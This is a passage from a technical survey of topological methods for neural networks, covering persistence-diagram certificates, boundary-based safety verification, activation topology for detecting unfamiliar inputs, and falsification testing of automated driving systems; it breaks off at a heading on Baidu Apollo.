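*Persistence stability for geometric complexes* (Chazal, de Silva and Oudot, 2012) contains the corresponding theorem for points joined by distance. If each point moves by at most δ, the distance between any two changes by at most 2δ, so the diagram moves by at most 2δ. Removing the square's loop would require the diagram to move by half the loop's lifetime, or 0.207, so the loop must survive whenever 2δ < 0.207, which means δ < 0.103. This can also be checked directly. The sides grow to at most 1 + 2δ and the diagonals shrink to at least √2 − 2δ, so for δ < 0.103 the sides still close the loop before any diagonal appears.

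This bound is conservative, since the loop survives every movement up to about 0.149. A side and a diagonal always share a corner, and that corner can't move directly away from the side's other end and directly towards the diagonal's other end at the same time. At 0.15, a suitable movement makes one side 1.202 long and one diagonal 1.199, so the loop never forms.

Adding points is also much more harmful than moving them. A fifth point in the centre of the square is 0.707 from every corner, so when the sides appear at t = 1, each one completes a triangle with the centre. The loop never forms, although the original four points haven't moved. A stray reflection in a LiDAR scan could add such a point.

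Chazal and colleagues showed that the theorem also holds for many infinite sets. If every point of such a set lies within δ of a point in a finite sample, the sample's diagram is within 2δ of the diagram of the whole set. This guarantee covers infinitely many points, but it concerns only their shape, and someone has to show that the sample is dense enough.

### From a stable diagram to a certified label

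A classifier needs a bound on how much its scores can change, as well as on how much the diagram can change. *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (Agerberg, Guidolin and colleagues, 2025) obtains this bound by making every step after the diagram Lipschitz. A function is K-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance w never moves its output by more than Kw.

The Stable Rank Network first turns the diagram into a list of numbers. In the version with reported results, the list holds half the lifetime of each loop, from longest to shortest. Suppose two diagrams are a distance w apart. Matched loops differ by at most w in both birth and death, so their half-lifetimes differ by at most w. An unmatched loop has a half-lifetime of at most w. Sorting the lists can't increase the largest difference between them, so the map from diagram to list is 1-Lipschitz.

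The list then passes through five layers of neurons that compute

u = (largest value of |xᵢ − wᵢ|) + b

instead of a weighted sum. If no input xᵢ changes by more than w, neither does u, so the whole stack is 1-Lipschitz however many layers it has. Ordinary layers can magnify a change. In the worked network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), changing each input by w can change y by 2w, and multiplying the limits of the two layers gives an even looser 4w. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such designs, points out that every network trained in the usual way has some Lipschitz constant, but its value is unknown. A useful certificate requires a constant that is known and small compared with the gaps between scores.

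Let M be the margin by which the correct class leads the runner-up. A change of w in the diagram can lower the correct score by at most Kw and raise another by at most Kw, so the label can't change while

w < M/(2K)

(Agerberg and colleagues print this inequality in the wrong direction. The general formula in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) gives the correct direction.) Computing M takes one run of the network, without search or branch and bound.

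Let h be half the lifetime of the longest-lived loop, and let the classifier score "ring" as h and "no ring" as 0.2 − h. Both scores are 1-Lipschitz. For the square, h = 0.207, so the scores are 0.207 and −0.007, M is 0.214 and the certified radius is 0.107. Moving each corner by at most δ moves the diagram by at most 2δ, so the label "ring" holds as long as no corner moves by more than 0.053.

### What the orbit experiment found

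Agerberg and colleagues tested the network on ORBIT5K, a synthetic collection of 5,000 point sets. Each set contains 1,000 points in a unit square, produced by starting at a random position and repeatedly applying

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + r·yₙ(1 − yₙ) and yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + r·xₙ₊₁(1 − xₙ₊₁)

and keeping only the fractional parts. The classifier has to work out which of five values of r generated the points. Some values leave large empty regions, which appear in the diagram as long-lived loops, so the task suits the method unusually well.

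They compared it with PersLay, an earlier network for persistence diagrams, which they rebuilt to use loops only. They computed certificates for their own network, but PersLay has none, so they attacked it and counted the test cases that withstood the attack.

| Largest change to the diagram | Stable Rank Network, certified | PersLay, not broken by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 79.6% | 84.4% |
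| 0.00001 | 79.6% | 27.4% |
| 0.01 | 78.8% | 27.4% |
| 0.1 | 74.6% | 24.8% |
| 1 | 51.3% | 24.8% |

Certificates understate robustness and attacks overstate it, so the advantage holds for changes to diagrams. It came with a drop of about five percentage points in ordinary accuracy. The original PersLay, which also uses components, reached 87.7%.

PersLay probably fails at such tiny distances because an attacker can add loops that vanish almost as soon as they appear. Adding them moves the diagram very little in bottleneck distance, but PersLay processes every one of them. In the Stable Rank Network, each loop only adds a number close to zero at the end of the list. But the attack edits the diagram directly, and there may be no set of 1,000 points that produces the edited diagram, so the 27.4% doesn't establish that anybody could fool PersLay by moving points.

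A change of 1 is large for these data. Diagrams from the two most similar classes are 2.7 apart on average, and two diagrams with different labels can't both have a certified radius above half the distance between them. In terms of the points themselves the change is small. The coordinates of the diagrams are multiplied by 1,000, and Agerberg and colleagues describe a scale based on the radius of balls growing around the points, on which moving each point by δ moves the diagram by at most δ. A change of 1 then covers movements of 0.001, about a thirtieth of the typical gap between neighbouring points. (Some software records the squared radius, which would change this conversion.)

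The experiment includes no other certified classifier, so it doesn't show whether topology certifies more than bounding an ordinary network would. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 isn't comparable, because it is measured on different data, with a limit on the change to each pixel. A fair test would give several certified methods the same point sets, let each point move up to the same distance, and compare how many labels each method could certify.

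### A stable diagram is not a stable output

The stability theorem only bounds how much the persistence diagram can change. Any claim about a network's output also needs a bound on everything the network computes from the diagram. The Stable Rank Network provides this second bound, which PersLay lacks.

A certificate without that part appears in *PHINN* (Yusuf, Takahashi and Bhaduri, 2026), which generates artificial time series for rare events such as market crashes. It slides a window along a series of readings and treats the d readings in each window as one point in d dimensions. A repeating signal traces a loop. If noise changes each reading by at most ε, each point moves by at most √d·ε, and a feature is certified as stable when its lifetime exceeds 2√d·ε.

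Yusuf and colleagues state that this certificate applies to the diagram of an observed series and does not directly certify the generative model's output. For six types of event, they report a "certified persistence ratio", the share of features in the diagrams that pass the test, of 0.94 to 0.98. Even if every feature in a diagram passed, a model could still generate an unrealistic crash from it.

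The threshold also seems too low. It would be right if the scale measured the radius of growing balls, but the paper defines the scale by the distance between points. On that scale, birth and death can each shift by 2√d·ε, so the lifetime has to exceed 4√d·ε. For the square, the printed rule would certify the loop for movements up to 0.207, although a movement of 0.15 is enough to destroy it.

### What persistence costs

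To track loops, the method has to consider every possible triangle. A set of n points has n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triangles, or about 166 million for 1,000 points and 167 billion for 10,000. Tracking voids, the hollow spaces inside closed surfaces, also requires tetrahedra, and 1,000 points have about 41 billion of those. *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020) notes that allocating memory for all these shapes can become the bottleneck.

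According to *Simplicial complexes and complex systems* (2018), the usual algorithm takes time proportional to the cube of the total number of these pieces in the worst case. *A Topology Layer for Machine Learning* (2019) gives a better worst-case limit, the time needed to multiply matrices of that size, and notes that real problems usually run faster because most matrix entries are zero. Finding only the components is much faster, since a simple merging algorithm can do it without any triangles.

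In low dimensions, a shortcut called the alpha complex keeps only triangles between neighbouring points. In the plane, this reduces the number of triangles for 1,000 points from 166 million to fewer than 2,000. The orbit experiment used this construction. But for n points in d dimensions, the number of pieces can grow as n to the power d/2. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values each, which makes the exponent 1,536, so the shortcut puts no useful limit on the number of pieces.

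Joining by distance avoids this growth, because once a computer has the distances between images, the rest of the computation doesn't depend on how many pixels each image has. But the guarantee weakens as the number of pixels grows. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 8/255, the image can move by up to √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. A loop in a cloud of such images is then certain to survive only if its lifetime exceeds four times that distance, or about 7. For comparison, two images can be at most 55.4 apart.

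A single image is far easier to process as a function on a grid. A cubical complex, which treats each pixel as a square with its edges and corners, has 4,225 pieces for a 32 × 32 image and about 1.6 million for a 640 × 640 one. *A roadmap for the computation of persistent homology* (2015) covers software for this. The diagram also moves by no more than the largest change in any pixel. For example, a ring of brightness 0.1 with brightness 0.9 inside and outside it forms a loop that lasts from 0.1 to 0.9. If every pixel changes by 0.1, the loop still has a lifetime of at least 0.6.

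The diagram leaves out information that a classifier may need. A "6" turned upside down is a "9" with exactly the same diagram, so no network that receives only the diagram can tell them apart, however strong its certificate.

### Checking only the boundary

General topology can also give a guarantee, without persistence diagrams or data. Under certain conditions, a verifier can prove a property over a whole input set by checking only the set's boundary. *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) brought this idea to neural networks from the study of differential equations.

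Their first version requires the network to be a homeomorphism on the input set, meaning a continuous function that never sends two inputs to the same output and has a continuous inverse. Such a function sends the boundary of the input set exactly onto the boundary of the output set. Neural ODEs, in which a network defines a continuous motion, have this property by design. But this property requires as many outputs as inputs, which rules out most classifiers.

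Liang, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives*, relaxed the condition to open maps. An open map sends the small region around any interior input to a region around its output, so interior inputs never produce boundary outputs. A network is an open map if

- no layer has more neurons than the one before it
- every weight matrix has full rank, so no layer discards more dimensions than its size requires
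- every activation function is continuous and strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, as sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU are.

To see why the boundary is enough, suppose every boundary input produces an output in a convex safe set, such as a box, but some interior input produces an output outside it. Then there is a direction in which that output lies further than anything in the safe set. Take the output that lies furthest in that direction. It must be on the boundary of the output set, since from any interior point of that set one could go a little further. So it came from a boundary input and must be safe, which is a contradiction.

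Liang and colleagues require only that the safe set be simply connected, meaning that any closed curve in it can shrink to a point. That isn't enough in three dimensions. A hollow shell is simply connected, but a network that returns its input unchanged could map the surface of a ball into the shell and the centre of the ball into the hollow, which is outside the safe set. Their experiments used convex safe sets, so this problem doesn't affect those results.

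Plain ReLU fails the third condition because it is flat for negative inputs, but the conclusion still holds if the safe set is convex. The theorem applies once we replace each ReLU with a leaky one that has a tiny slope and adjust the weights slightly to give them full rank. As these changes shrink to zero, the furthest output in any direction still comes from the boundary.

The worked network, with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output, therefore qualifies. Splitting on inputs could never prove the true property y ≤ 2, but four checks, one on each edge of the input square, prove it for the whole square. Neither ReLU's input changes sign on any edge, so the linear bounds there are exact. They give y = 2 where x₁ = 1, y = 0 where x₁ = −1, and y = 1 + x₁ on the other two edges.

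The rule against widening is essential. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which has one input and two hidden neurons, computes |x|. It returns 1 at both ends of the range from −1 to 1, which satisfies y ≥ 0.5, but it returns 0 at x = 0, which violates it.

Liang and colleagues measured the time needed to complete a proof on four small networks, splitting the set or its boundary more finely after each failed attempt:

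| Network | Whole set | Boundary or reduced set | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE, 2 inputs | 1,856 s | 516 s | 72% |
| Invertible network, 2 inputs | 306 s | 86 s | 72% |
| Invertible network, 3 inputs | 6.4–6.7 s | 4.1–4.4 s | about 35% |
| Non-invertible network, 2 inputs | 47.3 s | 35.6 s | 25% |

The last network isn't invertible over the whole input set, so the method found interior regions where it is invertible, removed them, and analysed the remaining 54% of the set. The time includes the 10 seconds spent finding those regions.

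A single pass over the boundary is slower than a single pass over the whole set. For the neural ODE it took 30 seconds instead of 3.3, because a square has four edges to analyse. Analysing only the boundary saves time when the input set has to be split into many pieces. Cutting each of n input ranges into k parts gives kⁿ boxes for the whole set and 2n·kⁿ⁻¹ pieces for the boundary, which has 2n faces. The boundary therefore has fewer pieces only when k exceeds 2n. With two inputs, the counts are equal at k = 4, which is where the measured times crossed. For a CIFAR-10 image, k would have to exceed 6,144.

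Analysing the boundary can still help before any splitting, because each face fixes one input. On a 12-dimensional cart-pole model, analysing the whole set failed, while analysing the unsplit boundary produced a proof after about two hours. For larger networks with 50 to 80 inputs and random weights, adding the boundary method to DeepZ narrowed the output ranges by 2% to 23% on average. With 3,072 inputs, fixing one would hardly change the bounds.

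Many practical networks, including the ACAS Xu networks and VGG-16, also break the rule against widening in their first layer. A verifier can apply the boundary method from a later layer onwards, but it then starts from an over-approximation with as many dimensions as that layer has neurons.

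## Reading a trained network's activations by their shape: unfamiliar inputs, data coverage and generalisation

The persistence-diagram classifier and the boundary method both use topology to prove a property for every input in a set. Most researchers who apply topology to neural networks only look for a link between a network's behaviour and the shape of the activations that a finite set of inputs produces in one layer. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) sorts applications of topology to neural networks into four areas: architecture, input and output spaces, internal activations, and training. Internal activations have attracted the most work.

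### How layers simplify each class

A Betti number is the number of features of one kind in a shape: β₀ is the number of components, β₁ the number of loops and β₂ the number of voids. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of deep neural networks*, tracked these numbers from layer to layer in networks that separate two classes. They generated points from known, complicated shapes, such as nine discs of one class filling the holes in a larger disc of the other. They trained at least 30 networks of each design until the networks classified every training point correctly and misclassified only about 0.01% of new points. After the points had passed through the layers, each class nearly always formed a single component without holes.

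Correct classification doesn't require this. Nine separate clusters of one class would also be classified correctly if they all lay on the same side of the final dividing line.

Naitzat and colleagues then turned to real data, including MNIST digits, which they compressed from 784 numbers to 50 to make the computation feasible. The table gives the total number of components, loops and voids in the class "0" at the finest scale they used:

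| Activation function | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 525 | 408 | 266 | 145 | 9 |
| Leaky ReLU | 525 | 340 | 108 | 16 | 1 |
| ReLU | 525 | 199 | 27 | 6 | 1 |

The counts depend heavily on the scale. At the coarsest scale, the class already had one component and no holes before it entered the network.

Naitzat and colleagues explain the differences between the rows by whether a function can merge points. ReLU can, because it sends every negative number to zero. Tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, never merges two numbers in exact arithmetic, so they attribute its effect to rounding. But leaky ReLU never merges numbers either, and rounding hardly affects it. Between layers of equal width, leaky ReLU can't change the true number of components or loops unless a weight matrix discards a dimension, yet the measured count fell from 340 after the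 first layer to 1 after the eighth. Much of the measured simplification therefore probably comes from changes in spacing, since spacing determines which points count as neighbours at the chosen scale.

### Batches of unfamiliar images

In *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, Datta, Hennig and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network also simplifies images unlike those it was trained on. They trained one ResNet18, a common image classifier, on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10. For unfamiliar images they used EMNIST, which extends MNIST to handwritten letters, and CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other kinds of object.

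They drew 150 images at random, recorded the 512 activations that each produced in the next-to-last layer, and computed the persistence diagram of the resulting 150 points. They repeated this 50,000 times for each collection. Their main measure was the average lifetime of the components.

Each merger of two components ends one lifetime, so 150 points give 149 lifetimes. The lifetimes are the lengths of the links in the shortest network joining all the points. For points at 0, 1, 2, 10 and 11 on a line, the links have lengths 1, 1, 8 and 1, so the average lifetime is 2.75.

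The 95% intervals for the average lifetime were:

| Images in the batch | Digit network | Photograph network |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.000–1.118 | 1.452–1.586 |
| Test | 0.996–1.113 | 1.529–1.719 |
| Unfamiliar | 1.303–1.460 | 2.272–2.460 |

Measured at the midpoints of the intervals, the average lifetime was 31% longer for unfamiliar images than for test images on the digit network, and 46% longer on the photograph network. A threshold between the intervals would sort nearly all such batches correctly. The longest lifetime in each batch was much less useful, because its intervals overlapped and on the digit network it was typically longer for training images than for unfamiliar ones. Loops were short-lived in every collection.

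The average lifetime mostly reflects how tightly the network packs similar images together. In a batch of ten well-separated classes, nine of the 149 links join different classes and the other 140 join neighbours within a class. The average distance from each point to its nearest neighbour might separate the batches just as well, so a detector based on persistent homology would need to beat that simpler measure.

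A camera system usually has to judge one image at a time, and a single unfamiliar image barely changes the average link length. In a typical batch of test photographs, one image would need a link about 16 units long, nearly ten times the usual length, to push the average above the test interval. Waiting for 150 unfamiliar frames would take five seconds at 30 frames per second. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so their links would be much shorter than links between randomly chosen images, and engineers would have to set a new threshold.

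Unfamiliar images can also produce short lifetimes. If something covers the lens, the camera may deliver 150 identical black frames. Their activations all lie at the same point, so the average lifetime is zero, and a detector that flags only long lifetimes would miss them. Datta and colleagues describe their results as groundwork for a detector and call for tests on more architectures and data.

### Detecting attacks, and attacking the detector

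Other methods produce a persistence diagram for a single input from the connections between neurons. One version gives each connection a strength, based on its weight and the activation passing through it. It then builds a graph by adding the connections from strongest to weakest, and records when groups of neurons join. Gebhart and Schrater used such graphs in 2017 to look for adversarial inputs, and Lacombe and colleagues used them in 2021 to look for unfamiliar ones. Datta and colleagues point out that the usual form of this graph links only neighbouring layers, so it doesn't suit networks with connections that skip layers, such as ResNet18.

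Topology can also help detect trojaned networks, which behave normally until the input contains a trigger chosen by an attacker, such as a sticker on a road sign. In 2021, Zheng and colleagues searched for the strong shortcuts that tampering can create between early and late layers.

To be useful on a vehicle, any of these methods would need a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. At 30 frames per second, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal images would raise 18 false alarms a minute. It would also have to outperform signals that take less computation, such as the classifier's own confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016.

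An attacker who knows how the detector works can optimise the attack against it too. The lifetime of a component depends on the distance between two particular points, so the attacker can calculate how moving either point would change the lifetime, which is all the information a gradient-based attack needs.

Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Topo-ADV*, used such gradients to attack two classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, PointNet and DGCNN. Their attack minimises

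10 × (classification term) + 0.001 × (topology term) + 5 × (geometry term)

The classification term rewards a wrong label, the topology term is meant to change the persistence diagram, and the geometry term keeps the altered object close to the original. After each step, the attack removes any movement that would lift a point off the object's surface.

On ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects, the attack fooled PointNet on 99.86% of objects and DGCNN on all of them, taking about eight seconds per object on a laptop. The paper's comparison of attacks doesn't support Nampoothiry and colleagues' suggestion that the classifiers rely on topological cues. The attack fooled PointNet 99.19% of the time with the classification term alone and 99.09% with the topology term added. Several older attacks that ignore topology reached 100%.

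The experiment matters more for what it implies about evading topological detectors. An evader would keep the diagram the same while changing the label, which is the reverse of the topology term's stated purpose of pushing the old and new topological summaries apart. But the main part of that term, as printed, is the squared difference between the summaries, so minimising it pulls them together, as an evader would want. Nampoothiry and colleagues attacked ordinary classifiers with no detector attached, so their success rates don't measure how often evasion would work.

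The stability theorem also helps an attacker, because a small change in the activations changes the persistence diagram only slightly. When an image lies close to the boundary between two classes, a tiny change can alter its predicted label while changing the diagram too little to trigger the detector.

### Predicting test error from the path of training

The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's average loss on new examples and on its training examples. Engineers normally estimate it with a test set, but some researchers have tried to predict it from the path the weights take during training. Each training step gives one setting of all the weights, which is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, measure how much of that space the path fills,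 using a dimension defined by persistent homology.

This dimension is defined using the sum of the components' lifetimes, each raised to a power α. It is the smallest α (strictly, the infimum) for which the sum stays below a fixed limit, however many points one picks from the path. On a line of length 1, n evenly spaced points have lifetimes of about 1/n, so the sum is about n × n^(−α), which stays bounded once α reaches 1. In a square with sides of length 1, the spacing is about 1/√n, so the sum is about n × n^(−α/2), which stays bounded once α reaches 2. The dimension is therefore 1 for the line and 2 for the square, as expected, and it can be a fraction for more irregular sets.

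A simplified bound shows why a low dimension should help. Assume that

- the n training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the new ones
- the loss always lies between 0 and B
- moving the weights by a distance w changes the loss by at most Lw
- the set of possible weight settings was fixed before anyone drew the training examples.

If this set has dimension D, about (1/r)^D balls of radius r can cover it. At the centre of one ball, a standard inequality limits how far the average over n examples can stray from the true average. Applying it to every centre at once adds the logarithm of the number of balls. Any other setting in the set lies within r of a centre, so its gap is larger by at most 2Lr. With probability at least 1 − γ, every setting in the set then satisfies

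gap ≤ 2Lr + B·√((D·ln(1/r) + ln(2/γ))/(2n))

For 50,000 examples, with B = L = 1, r = 0.001, γ = 0.05 and D = 2, the gap is at most 0.015. If D is instead a million, a modest number of weights for a network, the bound is 8.3, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 1.

The last assumption is false in practice, because the path depends on the training examples. The published bounds therefore contain another term that measures how much information the path and the examples share. That term can matter more than the dimension. For example, if a network has memorised its training examples and its weights have stopped moving, its path is a single point with dimension zero, but the network may still do badly on new examples.

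Any path with finitely many points has dimension zero. The estimates come from how the sum changes as more points are sampled, so they extrapolate from a few thousand training steps to an infinite set.

Birdal and colleagues say their bound needs no extra geometric or statistical assumptions about training compared with earlier work, though it still assumes a limit on how fast the loss can change. *Generalization Bounds with Data-dependent Fractal Dimensions* (2023), by Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Şimşekli, removes that assumption. It measures the distance between two weight settings by averaging how much their losses differ on each training example. The loss then only has to be continuous and bounded.

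Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, tested both versions. They trained networks with six learning rates (the size of each training step) and six batch sizes (the number of examples used per step). After each network had converged, they recorded 5,000 more steps and computed the two dimensions. The table gives the rank correlation of each quantity with the generalisation gap, for which the theory predicts a positive value in the first two columns:

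| Network and data | Dimension from distances between weights | Dimension from differences in loss | Learning rate divided by batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven layers, house prices | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Seven layers, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 |

On both image tasks, the ratio of two settings the engineer chose before training correlated more closely with the gap than either dimension did. The learning rate affects how far apart the recorded points lie, so it could influence both the dimension and the gap even if the two aren't directly linked.

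Tan and colleagues therefore fixed the batch size and removed the effect of the learning rate. For a five-layer MNIST network, the correlation between the first dimension and the gap fell from 0.67 overall to −0.08 at a batch size of 76. For the seven-layer MNIST network at a batch size of 32, it was still 0.81. On house prices, the correlation for the second dimension often had the wrong sign, reaching −0.82 in one case. In 20 of 24 further tests on MNIST, they found no significant dependence between dimension and gap once they accounted for the learning rate. They treat this as evidence of independence, although a weak dependence could also give a non-significant result.

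Tan and colleagues also trained networks on random labels first and then on the correct ones, which produces networks that fit the training data but do badly on new examples. For two combinations of network and data, these networks had lower dimensions than normally trained ones despite their larger generalisation gaps. On AlexNet, both dimensions were higher for the networks that generalised worse. When they varied the width of a CIFAR-100 network, neither dimension rose and fell with the generalisation gap.

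These failures don't disprove the bounds. A network can have a low dimension and a large gap if the shared-information term is large, and Tan and colleagues suggest that this term may dominate in some of their experiments. They add that it is unclear whether anyone can estimate it. Without an estimate, an engineer can't use the dimension to certify a network's error. Even with one, the bound would apply only to new examples from the training distribution, so a network trained on clear-weather photographs would have no guarantee in fog.

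### Whether the data cover the operating conditions

Persistent homology can find holes in a data set. Suppose an engineer records a runway camera with the sun at 5-degree steps of height and direction, and treats the two angles as coordinates on a flat grid. Each small square of four recordings forms a loop that appears at 5 degrees and vanishes at 7.07. If one recording is missing, the eight around it form a loop that lasts from 5 to 10 degrees, more than twice as long as the others. In two dimensions the engineer could see this gap on a plot, but the method also works with more conditions than anyone can plot.

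This method can't find a gap smaller than the spacing between recordings. Suppose glare blinds the camera whenever the sun is within 2 degrees of one position. That position could be the centre of a grid square, 3.5 degrees from each of the four nearest recordings. No recording would then capture the glare, but the grid would be complete and its diagram would show nothing unusual.

No other calculation on the recordings could reveal the glare either. A small enough ball around any condition missing from the data contains no recordings. Two cameras could behave identically outside that ball even if only one of them fails inside it. Both would produce the same recordings, so any method that uses only the recordings must give the same answer for both.

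A theorem by Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger, which Naitzat and colleagues cite, gives two conditions for recovering a whole shape from samples. Every point of the shape must lie within half a chosen radius of some sample, and the radius must be small compared with the shape's tightest bends. Balls of that radius around the samples then together have the same components, loops and voids as the shape. But the first condition assumes that the samples cover the shape, so the theorem can't be used to check coverage. Checking the second requires knowing the shape itself, and Naitzat and colleagues consider finding even the shape of the set of all cat images far beyond present methods.

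Random sampling can show that an aircraft rarely meets certain conditions. If 10,000 recordings are independent draws from real operation and none falls in a region that the engineer chose beforehand, then with 95% confidence that region accounts for less than about 0.03% of operation. The region itself could still be large, such as every combination of snow and darkness.

A large hole in the data also needs interpretation, because it may contain only impossible conditions. The sun is never high in the sky at midnight at any airport, so recordings plotted by time and sun height should leave that region empty. Conversely, a single recording labelled with the wrong sun angle could hide a real gap by landing in the middle of the hole and breaking up the loop around it.

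Checking coverage in a network's activations instead of its inputs can hide gaps in the data. If a network has learned to ignore brightness, images from noon and dusk produce nearly the same activations. A data set with no images from dusk would then look complete, and the engineer would have no evidence that the network ignores brightness at dusk.

Noise also makes it harder to compute the shape from images. In *Noise-Robust Topology Estimation of 2D Image Data via Neural Networks*, Peek, Skerritt and Chalup (2025) used persistent homology to count the holes in black-and-white images with up to 50 holes. This method made no errors on clean images, but at the highest noise level it was off by 11.9 holes on average, even after they had tuned it for that level. A neural network trained on similar noisy images was off by only 0.9. But on simulated images of porous material, which had at most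 24 holes, the same network was off by 161 on average at the highest noise level.

The practical uses that Peek and colleagues describe are in measurement, such as counting microscopic pores in bone and studying the pores in rock. The experiments on unfamiliar images, point-cloud attacks and training paths all used stored data sets, and none tested a topological method in a working vehicle, aircraft or robot. Naitzat and colleagues came closest to machine control in one of their checks on real data, where a network identified a type of defect in an electric motor drive from 49 measurements of current.

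## Automated driving systems in simulation: searching for the scenarios that cause failure

Topological methods describe recorded inputs. To find dangerous situations that nobody has recorded, engineers connect an automated driving system to a simulator and search a family of scenarios for one that makes the system fail. This search is called falsification.

### How many random tests it takes

The simplest method is to draw scenarios at random, in proportion to how often they occur in real traffic. If the system fails each test with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n tests without a failure is

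(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a system fails each test independently with a small probability p, its chance of passing n tests in a row is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is ln 20, or about 3. After n tests without failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion scenarios, it has to pass about three billion tests in a row. At one minute per test, that is 5,700 years of simulation. If one of the n tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

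The bound holds only if the random scenarios match real traffic, and only for one version of the software, so strictly speaking the count starts again after every update.

### Minimising a safety margin

A result of "pass" doesn't tell a search whether it is getting closer to a failure. Engineers therefore measure how close each run came. Suppose a pedestrian steps out d metres ahead of a car travelling at v metres per second and stays there. If the car reacts after half a second and then brakes at 5 m/s², it stops with a margin of

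m = d − 0.5v − v²/10

A negative margin means a collision. For a real driving system nobody has such a formula, and finding each value of m takes one run of the simulator.

A genetic algorithm, one common search method, makes small random changes to a scenario, runs the new versions and keeps the worst. Suppose it starts from v = 10 and d = 30, where the margin is 15 metres. Two random changes give v = 8 and d = 32, with a margin of 21.6, and v = 12 and d = 28, with a margin of 7.6. The algorithm keeps the second and changes it again. If it then tries v = 15 and d = 25, the margin is −5 and it has found a collision. In more complicated problems, the search can get stuck at a scenario that is worse than all its neighbours but still safe, so engineers usually start it from many different points.

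Signal temporal logic, a language for requirements that involve time, turns more complicated requirements into margins. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "always" takes the smallest over time. Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, test an engine controller that must always keep the speed below 100 mph or the engine below 4,300 revolutions per minute. The margin at each moment is

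max(100 − speed, 4,300 − revolutions)

At 105 mph and 4,250 rpm the formula gives 50, while at 90 mph and 4,400 rpm it gives 10. The second state looks closer to failure only because the formula compares mph with rpm. Engineers have to rescale such quantities, and the scale they choose affects which states the search explores.

### Looking for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure, whereas a search that minimises a margin doesn't account for how plausible a failure is. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 and applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, the aircraft collision-avoidance system.

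The method uses reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The program controls everything around the system under test, such as the pedestrian, the other cars and the sensor errors. At each step it chooses an event and receives the logarithm of that event's probability as a reward. If the run ends without a failure, it receives a large penalty that increases with how far the run was from failing.

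Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward for a failure is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. Suppose the car crashes if the pedestrian sprints into the road, which happens once in 10,000 encounters. It also crashes if the pedestrian hesitates, the road is wet and a sensor drops a reading, which are independent and each happen in one encounter in ten. The reward is −9.2 for the first crash and −6.9 for the second, so the program learns to produce the second, which is ten times as likely.

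These probabilities come from a model that somebody has to supply, and a failure that looks likely in the model may be rare on the road. The method also doesn't give the total probability of all failures, because it returns only individual ones.

### From a biased search to a failure rate

Importance sampling estimates that total from a search that deliberately favours dangerous scenarios. If scenario s makes up a share p(s) of real traffic but q(s) of the tests, each failure in it counts as p(s)/q(s) instead of 1. In this example, an engineer runs 1,000 tests and gives half of them to a rare but dangerous kind of encounter:

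| | Pedestrian hidden by a parked truck | Every other encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real traffic | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Share of the tests | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of each failure | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Failures in 500 tests | 100 | 0 |

The system failed 10% of the tests, but the estimated failure rate in real traffic is

(100 × 0.002 + 0 × 1.998)/1,000 = 0.0002

or one in 5,000. If the other encounters really are safe, the standard error of this estimate is just under 10%. Random testing would need about 555,000 tests for the same precision, and 1,000 random tests would have an 82% chance of finding no failure at all.

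However, 500 tests of other encounters without a failure show only that those encounters fail less than 0.6% of the time (3/500), which is thirty times the estimate. If one of those tests had failed, the estimate would have risen from 0.0002 to 0.0022. Importance sampling therefore reduces the number of tests needed for dangers engineers already suspect, but the 3/n bound still applies to everything else.

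A search can also use earlier test results to decide where to look next. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to predict which starting situations lead to failure, then correct it with results from the system under test. This is difficult because safe examples can outnumber failures by more than a million to one, so they propose using equal numbers of both in each training batch.

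Yang and colleagues' method draws a fraction ε of its tests from natural traffic. For each of the rest, it keeps drawing scenarios until the network predicts a high enough chance of failure. The natural tests ensure that the search never excludes a scenario, which Yang and colleagues describe as a guarantee of covering every failure, but the guarantee assumes unlimited testing. If ε = 0.1 and the network overlooks a failure that occurs once in a billion encounters, finding that failure would take ten billion tests on average.

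### What a search found in Baidu Apollo

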